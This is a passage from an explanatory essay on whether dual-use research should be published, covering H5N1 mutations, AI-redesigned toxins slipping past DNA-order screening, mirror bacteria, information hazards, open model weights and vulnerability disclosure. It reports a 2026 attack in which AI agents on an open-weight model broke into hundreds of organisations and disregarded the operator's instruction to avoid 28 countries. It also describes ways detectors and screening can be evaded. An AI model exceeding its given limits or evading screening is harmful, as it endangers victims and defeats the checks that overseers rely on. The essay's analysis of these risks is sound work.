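where each term is a probability, given that the earlier steps have succeeded. Publishing the mutations raises only the last one. Suppose the first three are 10%, 10% and 20%. If publication doubles the chance of recognition from 50% to 100%, the chance of a timely warning goes from 0.1% to 0.2%.

Butler reported in 2012 that surveillance worldwide had added partial sequences from only 160 H5N1 samples to GenBank, the main public sequence database, in the previous year. GenBank held sequences from just 24 H5N1 samples from pigs, although pigs catch both human and bird flu, so the viruses can exchange genes in them. H5N1 makes pigs only mildly ill, so farmers have little reason to test them. For bird flu of all types, CIDRAP reports about 400 sequenced viruses in 2010, when the world had 21 billion poultry, or about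 one virus for every 50 million birds. Nearly all the sequences came from a few countries.

Surveillance was also slow, with laboratories often sequencing samples months or years after collecting them. Money was one reason, but many researchers also preferred to publish their own findings before sharing the sequences, so academic publication lags were slowing the surveillance that was supposed to use Fouchier's results. Ilaria Capua, an Italian specialist in animal flu, asked whether anyone could pick up a mutation in real time and stop a pandemic, and answered, "Not with the surveillance we have now."

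Fouchier replied that many countries had more data, and newer data, than they put in GenBank. He thought a warning that came weeks late might still be better than none. But a warning is only useful if someone can act on it, and by then H5N1 was endemic in China, Vietnam, Indonesia, Bangladesh, India and Egypt. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated that eliminating it in such countries would take at least a decade. Anthony Fauci, who directed the US institute that funds most infectious disease research, conceded that surveillance would be the immediate benefit in a perfect world, but said the logistics would be difficult.

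The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch raised a problem that better sampling would not solve. He pointed out that H5N1 could become transmissible in many other ways, and that people might conclude they need not worry as long as the reported mutations are absent. In the formula above, the chance of recognition therefore never reaches 100%, however widely the papers circulate. A partial list can even do harm if it leads a laboratory to set aside a virus it would otherwise have examined.

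More than a dozen flu experts told *Nature* that the research was also valuable because it showed that H5N1 could probably evolve to spread between people. Capua called this the most important message. She wanted donors to spend more on controlling outbreaks in poultry, and others wanted faster ways of making vaccines. But the broad conclusion, which the journals had already agreed to print, was enough to make the case for these measures. The details mattered to laboratories that could look for them in samples, and few could in 2012.

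### H5N1 surveillance since 2012

In the same issue of *Science* as Fouchier's paper, Colin Russell and colleagues compared the reported mutations with sequences that surveillance had already collected. Two of the mutations were common in wild viruses, so some strains might need only three more. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also compiled an inventory of worrying genetic changes in H5N1 so that laboratories around the world could check their sequences against it.

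The clearest test began in 2024, when H5N1 spread among American dairy cattle. After a Texas dairy worker caught it, the CDC published an analysis of his virus within days. The CDC found one change that researchers had linked to growth in mammals. That change was among the five in Fouchier's virus, but flu researchers had known of it for years before his experiment. The CDC found no changes in the surface protein that would help the virus attach to cells in the human airway. That December, it reported changes in the surface protein of a virus from a severely ill patient in Louisiana, which might have helped the virus attach to human cells. Samples from the patient's own poultry lacked these changes, so they probably arose during the infection, and testing birds would not have revealed them beforehand.

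In both cases, knowing which changes matter let health officials judge a virus soon after they found it, but finding it was still the hard part. Genetic analysis later suggested that H5N1 had entered the cattle through a single spillover from birds and circulated for about four months before anyone noticed, even though the United States has some of the best laboratories in the world. When the US Department of Agriculture released more than 200 sequences in April 2024, it left out the collection dates and places that outside scientists needed to trace the spread. The virus also seems to have passed between cows mainly through milk and milking equipment, and monitoring poultry and pigs for airborne flu would have missed the infected cows.

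Lipsitch's objection has held up well too. In December 2024, researchers at Scripps Research in California reported that a single change to the cattle virus's surface protein made the protein prefer human-type receptors in laboratory tests, whereas earlier H5N1 strains had needed several changes. They tested only the protein, and a virus needs more than a preference for human-type receptors to spread between people, but the result shows that a list made from one strain can understate the danger of another.

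Surveillance programs have thus used research on dangerous mutations, although only part of it came from the 2012 papers. Fouchier and Kawaoka originally described a health authority finding the dangerous combination in animals and eliminating it before it reached people, but there is no public record of this happening.

### AI-designed proteins and DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can monitor risk more easily than flu laboratories can, because every order passes through their computers before it ships. Their screening software compares each order with the genes of known toxins and pathogens. In 2023 two Microsoft researchers, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, discovered that AI tools could be used to evade this software.

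A gene encodes a protein, a chain of amino acids whose folded shape largely determines what it does. The screening software looked mainly for similar sequences, but given a protein's shape, AI design tools can generate quite different sequences that should fold the same way. Horvitz and Wittmann used freely available tools to produce thousands of rewritten versions of ricin, a plant poison. The versions got through when two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran them through their software at the researchers' request.

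The researchers then borrowed coordinated disclosure from computer security. In a Microsoft podcast, Wittmann recalls that the major screening systems had a first fix within a week or two. To check that the fix worked for more than ricin, the team extended the test to 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins and generated about 76,000 variants. They predicted the shape of nearly all of them and scored each on how realistic it looked and how closely it resembled the original. The variants that scored well on both were the most likely to work, so catching them mattered most.

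Before the repair, results varied between screening tools, and some tools caught almost none of the most likely variants. Afterwards, the software missed about 3%, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Nobody made any of the proteins, so it is unclear how many would have been toxic. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, said in WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* that laboratory work would be an important reality check, but that treaties against biological weapons might forbid it.

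The protection a 3% miss rate gives depends on what the attacker knows. Someone who ordered variants at random would need about 23 for an even chance of getting one past the software, which would probably flag all the others. Someone who knew which variants the software missed would need to order only one, so the list of test results was more sensitive than the sequences alone.

This distinction determined how the team published. Around July 2024, it told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members, about the flaw and the repair. A shortened paper followed in December 2024, and the full study appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025. Wittmann says the team spent a year and a half to two years deciding what to publish and how. Some of the experts it consulted wanted everything published so that people could build defences, while others thought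 the information too dangerous to share at all. The reviewers for *Science* then asked for details that the team had left out.

The authors entrusted the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead, describes three levels of restricted material. The lowest contains the rewritten sequences, the next adds whether the software caught each one, and the highest contains the code that generates and tests them. At each level, the authors asked how much easier the material would make an attack for someone who could already download the same AI tools. This comparison also let them restore a good deal of material they had cut from the 2024 version.

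Researchers who want access must give their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Rejected applicants receive the reasons and can contest them. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* adds that successful applicants sign agreements with non-disclosure terms, and that the rules provide for releasing the material once the risk has passed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely.

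*Nature* had concluded in 2012 that nobody could run such a list, and the H5N1 episode seemed to prove it. The Microsoft team answered several of the journal's practical questions by naming who holds the data, who decides and who pays. Its case was also easier, because a few dozen companies do much of the world's DNA synthesis and a software update could protect them without their customers knowing why. The H5N1 details would have had to reach veterinary laboratories, hospitals and governments in every country with infected poultry. Nobody has yet shown that the new scheme could cope with so many users. Others are nevertheless taking up the idea, and *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a January 2026 proposal to grade access to biological AI tools in a similar way.

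The repair will also go out of date. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a co-author of the study, would like to see the test repeated every six months, since the AI tools it used are already two years old. The repaired software still works only if a rewritten protein resembles something in nature. Newer tools can design proteins from a description of a function, and the results may resemble nothing known. To catch those, Wittmann says, screeners will have to predict what an unfamiliar protein does, which is roughly the problem the designers are trying to solve.

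The list of known dangers is incomplete. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains that official lists name toxins and pathogens but not the sequences to look for, and in 2025 the industry formed a separate consortium to compile them. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a collection of interviews with biosecurity experts, one interviewee complains that the government gives screeners only some of the sequences it believes to be dangerous, because it fears the information will spread. A company could then unknowingly sell a customer a sequence that officials know is harmful. The interviewee thinks this is probably the best argument against keeping such information secret.

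Few people seem to be trying to get past the screening software. Diggans says Twist has referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. That count excludes any orders the software missed, but attempts still appear to be far rarer than attacks on computers.

### The warning about mirror life

In the H5N1 and Microsoft cases, somebody had already demonstrated the danger, at least on a computer. In December 2024 a group of scientists published a warning about organisms that nobody can yet make.

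Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. The viruses and amoebae that limit ordinary bacteria would probably have trouble attacking it too. In the worst case, it could spread through the environment like an invasive species and cause fatal infections in people, animals and perhaps plants.

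The warning about mirror-image bacteria appeared in *Science*, supported by a 299-page technical report. Zimmer (2024) reported in the New York Times that the warning's 38 authors wanted a ban on research that could lead to such an organism. Two of them, writing for Think Global Health, estimated that it was 10 to 30 years away. Scientists still cannot make all the mirror-image components needed, and nobody has assembled even an ordinary living bacterium entirely from non-living parts.

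The authors went public early because a few scientists, including some of their own number, had been working openly towards mirror bacteria. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had received a US government grant for such work and gave it up. Keeping quiet would have left others to carry on without knowing the risk. Stopping at that stage would also cause little disruption, because no company or laboratory yet depended on the technology. The authors doubted that anyone could stop a determined person from building mirror bacteria once the methods existed. Designers could make the bacteria dependent on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but someone with moderate training could probably remove that safeguard.

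The response was fast by the standards of science policy. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers met at Asilomar in California and signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. That spring, the two authors wrote that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. Conferences in Paris and Manchester followed that year, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. It is difficult to decide where research should stop. Mirror-image proteins may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and the authors want that work to continue, but some of the same components would be useful for building a whole cell.

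A public warning may also give someone the idea. One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours, speaking about biological threats in general, worries that raising awareness could inspire more people to exploit them, and compares this with the early 1940s, when the mere possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely guarded secret. Lewis and colleagues cite evidence that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme. Another interviewee, however, thinks that an adversary capable of using advanced biotechnology can read the scientific literature anyway, and that people without the skills could not carry out the idea.

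For mirror life, the second view seems stronger for now. The idea was already in print, and building the organism would take resources and expertise that no terrorist group is known to have. Those barriers will be lower if the methods become routine, and by then the warning will have been public for decades and impossible to withdraw. The authors are betting that rules will be in place before that happens.

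Because of the early warning, monitors can also watch for a complete mirror-image genome, mirror versions of the machinery that cells use to make proteins, and the first ordinary cell built from scratch. All three would probably come before a mirror bacterium. Detecting the bacterium itself would require new equipment. The enzymes in standard genetic tests do not copy mirror-image DNA, so a hospital laboratory could miss the infection when testing a patient's blood.

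## How publication helps misusers and gives monitors more to watch

The scientists who warned about mirror life knew that their warning might also give someone the idea of making it. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies such risks by the kind of information that spreads. A data hazard comes from details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a well-prepared person can develop alone, such as using fission to make a bomb. Demonstrating that the idea works makes others more likely to try it and succeed. An attention hazard comes from pointing out that something already known is especially dangerous.

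Monitors' routine work creates attention hazards. There are many ways to do harm, so an attacker has to search for the best ones, and anyone who publishes a ranking of the worst threats does part of that search. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, Japan saw Western powers publicly renounce biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol and concluded that they must think the weapons useful. It developed its own and used them in the Second World War. Hiding an idea can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom recalls that *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

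How much a publication helps an attacker depends on what the attacker still lacks. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. The hardest piece to find is the most hazardous, and it becomes more hazardous as the other pieces become available. That piece may be a laboratory technique or a practical skill instead of an experimental result. Publishing the genome of a dangerous virus gave attackers little when nobody could build a virus from its sequence, but it gives them more as DNA synthesis improves. Nobody can withdraw a paper from everyone who has read it, so researchers have to consider what future technology will let readers do with it.

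### Which attackers gain

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) listed factors that determine who benefits from publication. They were responding to an argument about GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of the delay borrowed their arguments from computer security. They said that attackers would build such a model anyway, that defenders needed to study it, and that secrecy does not work. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and released a version to prove the point. Shevlane and Dafoe agreed that these arguments often hold for software flaws, and asked what has to be true for them to hold elsewhere.

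On the attackers' side, they consider whether people who would misuse the knowledge would have it anyway, by discovering it or getting it from one another. They then consider whether those people can use it. Attackers have to read and understand the paper, and it may contain everything they need or only a small part. A rough way to combine these factors is

extra attackers = number of possible attackers × chance they can use it × chance they would not have had it anyway

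The figures below are invented, but they show who matters most.

| Group | Number | Can use it | Would have it anyway | Extra attackers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States with strong laboratories | 5 | 100% | 80% | 1 |
| Skilled groups | 100 | 50% | 5% | About 48 |
| Novices | 1,000 | 1% | 0% | 10 |

Most of the extra danger comes from people who are good enough to apply the result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Who falls in it depends on what the researchers release. A scientific insight mainly helps skilled people. Code helps less skilled people, since experts could have written it from the paper, and trained model weights help those who cannot afford the training. If a ready-made tool raised novices' chance of success from 1% to 20%, then 200 of every 1,000 who tried would succeed instead of 10.

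Publishing a result can therefore be risky even if a hostile state could work it out for itself. Lewis and colleagues think that easily discovered information is fairly safe to share when the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated ones. But when there are many unsophisticated attackers, a lot of them would never make even an easy discovery on their own.

Researchers also argue that withholding a paper is pointless because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as a reason to publish, because if every group reasoned this way, everything would be published. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to adopt. That is good advice for a journal or a funder, which can set a rule for many groups. But a single laboratory cannot bind its competitors, and if they will publish next month anyway, withholding its paper delays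 the findings by about a month.

### Whether defenders can use the same knowledge

Defenders gain little from a paper if they already knew about the danger, if few people will work on a solution, or if no good solution exists. Even a good solution has to reach everyone at risk.

In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He wrote that there was no simple and completely effective countermeasure short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Publishing security flaws was normal in computer security, but software makers can fix flaws over the internet, while someone has to visit each building to change its locks.

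The imbalance is greater with nuclear weapons. The design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium helps a government that wants a bomb, but doesn't help its neighbour build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publishing enrichment research in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities and given neither a defence.

They expected AI to be a harder case than software because much of its misuse exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and a software update can't change that habit. Software might detect fake voices, but using it widely could mean monitoring private calls and wrongly flagging some of them. They tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and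 more often than in computer security. They did not count the other benefits of open science, which might still justify publishing in some of those cases.

### A software flaw, a quantum circuit and a pathogen method

The same factors lead to different answers for three kinds of result.

| | Software flaw | More efficient quantum circuit for breaking ECC | Method for making a virus resist a vaccine |
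| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful | Perhaps, if they have a strong quantum programme | A few states might |
| Can they use it? | Often at once | Only with a large enough quantum computer | Only with the virus, a laboratory and practical skill |
| Can more defenders help? | Yes, many programmers can | Many can check the estimate and install the defence | Few laboratories can do the work |
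| Is there a fix? | Usually, within weeks | Yes, post-quantum encryption | Sometimes none |
| Does the fix spread? | Often automatically | Over several years | Only after testing, manufacture and delivery |

Publishing the software flaw usually makes sense once a patch exists, because attackers may already know about the flaw and users who install the patch are safe from it.

Publishing the quantum circuit does little harm at first, because nobody can use it for an attack yet. However, defenders can learn most of what they need from the size of the machine it requires. Publishing the circuit itself lets cryptographers check that figure and look for improvements, but it will also save work for whoever first has a suitable machine.

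The case for publication is weakest for the pathogen method, as an Australian experiment shows. In 2001 researchers who wanted to control mouse populations added an immune-system gene to mousepox, and the modified virus killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the same change might let smallpox overcome its vaccine. The Australian government thought publication was safer, partly because another group might otherwise make a similar virus without realising the danger. Some experts also credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs, since it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough.

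Lewis and colleagues think disclosure needed stronger reasons in this case, because the worst outcome was a catastrophe for civilisation and the experiment supplied a large part of what a misuser would need. The general finding would probably have been enough to justify the drug research, since publication was useful mostly as a warning, and it was mostly the details that helped misusers.

### How openness can weaken monitoring

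Besides making attacks easier, publication can make danger harder to track. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considers what would happen if developers freely shared their algorithms, source code and scientific ideas. Progress would speed up, leaving the world less time to prepare for very advanced AI. Safety research might also fall behind other AI research, because safety researchers would probably share their work anyway and so would gain less from a general move towards openness.

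Bostrom expected openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI development, because much AI research was already public and companies that could not keep their discoveries to themselves might invest less in making them. This weakens the argument that openness reduces warning time, since delaying publication of a result gives monitors more warning only if it slows developers by more than the length of the delay.

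He gave more weight to the number of developers near the frontier. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the leader from the rest. Suppose making an advanced system safe takes six months after it is otherwise ready. A developer with a two-year lead can stop to do this work, but one with a two-month lead would be overtaken by a less careful competitor if it stopped. A larger field is also more likely to include a developer who goes ahead regardless. If each developer has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three developers and 64% with twenty.

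The more laboratories there are with dangerous projects, the less likely a monitor is to catch every one. A monitor with a 95% chance of spotting such a project at any one laboratory has an 86% chance of spotting all of them if three laboratories have one, but only a 36% chance if twenty do. In practice the chance would probably be even lower, because the monitor's staff would have to divide their time among more laboratories.

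Bostrom points out, however, that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise advanced AI. He also favours letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. A laboratory can allow that without publishing its algorithms, so the best kind of openness for monitoring may differ from the kind that helps competitors catch up.

Publication also helps governments judge how their secret programmes compare with public research. A government with a hidden quantum computing project can check its designs against the published ones. If it is behind, it learns that something better exists and where to look. It can keep quiet about any lead it finds, and outsiders learn nothing about the project. Bostrom's 2011 paper suggests that a bigger technological lead may leak faster. If so, a country that is already far ahead gains little by pushing further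 and mainly speeds up its rivals. He thinks it might be counterproductive for a country already superior in conventional weapons to invent the fission bomb long before its enemies could.

Publication can also reveal the monitors' own methods. If a rival learns which milestones outsiders look for, it knows what to conceal. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a small demonstration of this with Grover, a model that University of Washington researchers built to write fake news so that they could learn to detect it. When the researchers filtered Grover's articles with their detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect. Training the detector on many such articles restored its accuracy, but a real forger would not have supplied them. Shevlane and Dafoe take this as one reason not to make a detector freely available.

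### Released model weights

Publishing an AI model's weights creates a monitoring problem that publishing a paper does not. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can look for suspicious requests, refuse them, close accounts and change the model. Once people download the weights, they can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot see what they ask. They can also train it further to remove its safeguards. If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it cannot get the copies back.

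A 2026 attack shows how much one person can do with such a model. Ezra and Zhang (2026) describe it in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an article in the newsletter of the investment firm a16z. On 31 August, a single operator directed a few hundred AI agents at a print-management server that schools and offices use. The agents set up a test laboratory, wrote attacks on two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and got a list of targets from an internet scanning service. They broke into the first real victim less than four hours after starting from an empty workspace. The next morning they compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

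The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The operator had used a cheap open-weight model rather than a leading American one. The operator had also told the agents to avoid 28 countries, but they did not follow the instruction.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot reliably tell when someone is running hundreds of copies to break into computers. A company that rents out the hardware might notice, but an operator can spread the copies across several companies or use their own hardware. Monitors would then have to look for signs of the attacks instead of signs that the copies are running.

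Open weights do help with other monitoring tasks. Outsiders can test the model as often as they like, examine how it works, and check the developer's claims about it, as they did when comparing perplexity with capability. They can also keep testing a version after the company has replaced it. So a release can improve outsiders' estimates of a model's capabilities while making it harder for anyone to see how people use it.

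### What happened after software flaws became public

Computer security has the best evidence on whether attackers use what researchers publish. The field's usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell the software's maker about a flaw and wait, often 90 days, before publishing it. The wait gives the maker time to write a patch, and the deadline discourages it from ignoring the flaw.

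Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, begin with a simple model of the attacker. It costs *C*₀ to develop or obtain working attack code, after which an attacker can launch up to *K* attacks at a cost of *c* each. A fraction *n* of computers have the flaw, and a fraction *θ* of their owners have patched it. If a successful attack is worth *ρ*, attacking pays when

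*K* × (*ρn*(1 − *θ*) − *c*) > *C*₀

Publishing a software flaw tells more attackers about it and makes attack code easier to write, but it also lets users take precautions. A patch protects those who install it, but attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. We therefore can't tell from the model whether publication leads to more attacks.

To test whether publishing security flaws leads to more attacks, researchers set up 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate traffic. They counted attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. Attackers used only 44 of the flaws. The researchers compared flaws before and after publication with flaws that stayed secret, and estimated that publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day.

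That number is too high because of a sign error in the calculation. Between two of the periods in January 2003, attacks on published but unpatched flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day, but the paper counts this as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, the average effect of publication is about 0.25 attacks a day. The paper also estimates that patches for known flaws prevented 0.48 attacks a day, but the correction reduces that to almost zero. A separate regression, which allowed for lasting differences between flaws, put the effect of publication at 0.11 attacks a day, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates behind it.

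In the data, the first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, but only 16 days after one was published with a patch. The researchers concluded that patches give attackers information that helps them develop tools faster. A waiting period gives the software's maker time to write the patch, but doesn't protect users who are slow to install it.

A larger study directly compared immediate and coordinated disclosure. Ransbotham and Mitra (2016) used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, as they describe in *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, a post for the LSE Business Review. Bhattacharya's summary of the journal article behind the post, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, dates the alerts to 2006 and 2007. Immediate disclosure made attacks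 start sooner, spread faster and reach more firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same because they also ended sooner. Ransbotham and Mitra think they ended sooner because defenders put countermeasures in place faster.

They do not conclude that coordinated disclosure is better. The same number of attacks over a shorter time may suit a firm that can respond quickly, but they warn that poorer and less sophisticated people may bear more of the harm. They also suspect that disclosure helps overburdened defenders less. Discoverers choose how to disclose a flaw, so the flaws in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

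### Faster attacks on published flaws

Both studies predate AI that can write attack code. Such AI reduces *C*₀, a cost to the attacker in Arora and colleagues' model. If *C*₀ falls nearly to zero, attacking is worthwhile even when few computers remain unpatched, and more people are able to try.

Attackers already exploit some flaws much faster than users repair them. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to have used. The agents in the print-server attack broke into their first victim four days after the flaws became public. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*, the security company Rapid7 found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US government's list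 of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation.

The most detailed recent figures are less alarming. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 flaws whose first known use by attackers was in the first half of the year.

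| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploited on or before the day of publication | 28.9% | 23.4% |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days | 80 days |

VulnCheck's median is much longer than Rapid7's partly because VulnCheck's list includes many flaws that the government list leaves out. Of 61 flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers use on its own decoy machines, only 12 were on the government list.

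The drop in the median from 120 days to 80 may not mean that attackers have become that much faster. The number of newly published flaws rose by 45% from the previous half-year, giving attackers more recent ones to choose from, and this alone would lower the median. About 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025. The share exploited on or before publication has also returned to its 2024 level, which was 23.6% according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*. In those cases, defenders learned from publication about an attack already in progress.

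The flaws that AI discovers have not proved unusually dangerous so far either. VulnCheck found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 such flaws (1.3%), about the same rate as for all flaws. VulnCheck sells data on exploited flaws, so it has no commercial reason to play down the threat. But its figures stop in June, before the print-server attack, and evidence of an attack often appears long after the flaw does.

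AI may be a bigger threat to the waiting period. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw well before the public patch was available, after he told them roughly what it was about. The programmer Simon Willison commented that open-source projects could not keep their existing embargoes if a rumour was enough to find a flaw. Coordinated disclosure depends on warning people that a problem exists without showing attackers how to exploit it, but for some software the warning may now be enough for attackers to work that out.

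Leaks during the waiting period are therefore more harmful too. Ezra and Zhang report that two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, leaked in October 2026. Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit them 12 hours before the fix and four days before the official disclosure. A shorter wait would reduce the risk of a leak but give software makers less time to prepare a patch. AI could help them write patches faster, but their customers would still have to install the patches.

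### Heninger's case for publishing quantum attacks

In February 2026, Aaronson questioned whether researchers should keep publishing quantum attack estimates, a concern that friends who build quantum computers had also raised with him. The cryptographer Nadia Heninger objected strongly. She told him that her field had already settled firmly on publishing after a waiting period, often 90 days. A full break of RSA-2048 would have unusually high stakes, but she did not think the principles were any different.

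Her argument partly changed Aaronson's mind. He wrote that groups with better attacks should probably disclose them, and that cryptographers would support them for it. He still saw a risk that hackers would run a published circuit on quantum computers that companies offer over the internet. He weighed that risk against the value of clearly warning the public to change encryption sooner.

Heninger's conclusion is stronger than her comparison. A software maker uses the 90 days to create a patch. With quantum attacks, the replacement algorithms have been available since 2024, and the slow part is installing them. If migration takes five years, 90 days is about 5% of it, and a wait that long would mostly delay the warning. Attackers also cannot use the circuit yet, so there is less reason to wait. Both points favour prompt publication until a machine that can run the circuit exists.

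Publication becomes less favourable as quantum computers approach the size an attack needs. Suppose a new circuit halves the number of qubits required, and machines double in size every eighteen months. For an attacker who would not have found the circuit independently, publication brings the attack forward by eighteen months. Organisations that finish migrating to quantum-resistant encryption early because of the warning benefit, but those that ignore it or cannot replace their equipment in time are worse off than if the circuit had stayed secret. Migration also cannot protect messages that an attacker has already recorded.

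Aaronson's hackers would be easier to watch than people running an open-weight model, because they would have to submit the circuit to a company's quantum computer. An operator who knew the published version could look for it among customers' jobs. But the hackers might disguise the circuit, and a government with its own quantum computer would not need to submit it to anyone.

The comparison with software is weaker when a flaw can't be patched. One of the students who rebuilt GPT-2 criticised OpenAI for delaying the model by several months, when software researchers often wait only about one. Programmers can usually fix a software flaw in a month, but nobody could have taught readers to stop trusting fluent text in that time, or even in several months. By the same reasoning, the mousepox result would have had to be withheld until someone developed a drug that worked against the modified virus,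 and nobody in 2001 could have said when that would be.

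## What withholding and delaying results cost

Withholding a result can prevent misuse, but it also does harm, mostly to people who had no part in the decision. The most direct harm is that defenders learn about the result late, which also leaves their customers exposed for longer.

Errors also last longer when a group shows its work to nobody. The group may misjudge how dangerous the work is, and officials who rely on the group will then prepare for the wrong risks. Other researchers repeat the work, usually at taxpayers' expense.

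Withholding or delaying results delays public benefits such as a drug or a better cipher, and researchers lose credit. Philip Campbell of *Nature* warned the National Academies committee that delay and uncertainty about publishing may discourage young scientists from entering a field. That would leave fewer people able to check the field's results.

Withholding or delaying results also limits knowledge of the danger to a few people. They can prepare for it or profit from what they know, while everyone else depends on their goodwill. Small organisations and countries without a leading laboratory are usually among those left out.

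### How long a secret lasts

Independent rediscovery, in which another group finds a withheld result by itself, limits what a delay can achieve. Suppose that other groups together would find the result at an average rate of *r* times a year. The chance that nobody has found it after *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*), and a planned delay of *D* years keeps the result exclusive for an average of

(1 − *e*^(−*rD*)) / *r* years

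If ten groups are working on similar problems, and each would take ten years on average, *r* is 1.

| Planned delay | Average time the result stays exclusive | Chance that it lasts the whole delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 2.7 months | 78% |
| 6 months | 4.7 months | 61% |
| 1 year | 7.6 months | 37% |
| 5 years | 11.9 months | Under 1% |

Extending the delay from one year to five adds only about four months during which no one else knows the result, but defenders may wait four more years for the warning. How long they wait depends on who rediscovers the result. An academic will probably publish it, which also warns defenders, but an attacker will keep quiet, and any further delay then protects the attacker by keeping defenders unaware.

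Nobody can reliably measure the rediscovery rate, *r*, because groups that rediscover something and keep it secret leave no public record. The rate also rises when people learn that a solution exists. Google withheld circuits in 2026, and a researcher reconstructed them within about two months.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Around 1970, James Ellis of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ had the idea of public-key encryption. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, essentially the one now called RSA, and Malcolm Williamson soon added a method for agreeing on a key. GCHQ kept all of this classified until December 1997 (Ivezic 2026, *The Coming CRQC Blackout*), a month after Ellis died.

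GCHQ kept Cocks's discovery secret for 24 years, but outside researchers found the same methods much sooner. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea of public-key cryptography and a key-agreement method in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman developed RSA in 1977. For the first few years, secrecy may have kept strong encryption from governments whose messages GCHQ wanted to read, but after that it mainly hid the fact that GCHQ had been first.

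The public therefore waited about four years for RSA instead of 24. Academics had to reinvent the field, and the British inventors went without recognition for most of their careers. MIT held the American patent on RSA until 2000. Secrecy may also have hurt GCHQ's own work. Its researchers seem to have missed digital signatures, which Diffie and Hellman described in their 1976 paper, and a wider group of readers might have spotted the idea sooner.

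### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM

In 1974, while designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), IBM researchers discovered a powerful attack that works by comparing pairs of messages, now called differential cryptanalysis. The US government adopted DES in 1977. IBM kept the attack secret, which protected more than GCHQ's secrecy did, and outsiders took much longer to rediscover it than GCHQ's secret.

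Many ciphers mix a key *k* into a message *x* with an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which flips each bit of *x* where *k* has a 1. If an attacker has two messages *x* and *y* encrypted with the same key, then

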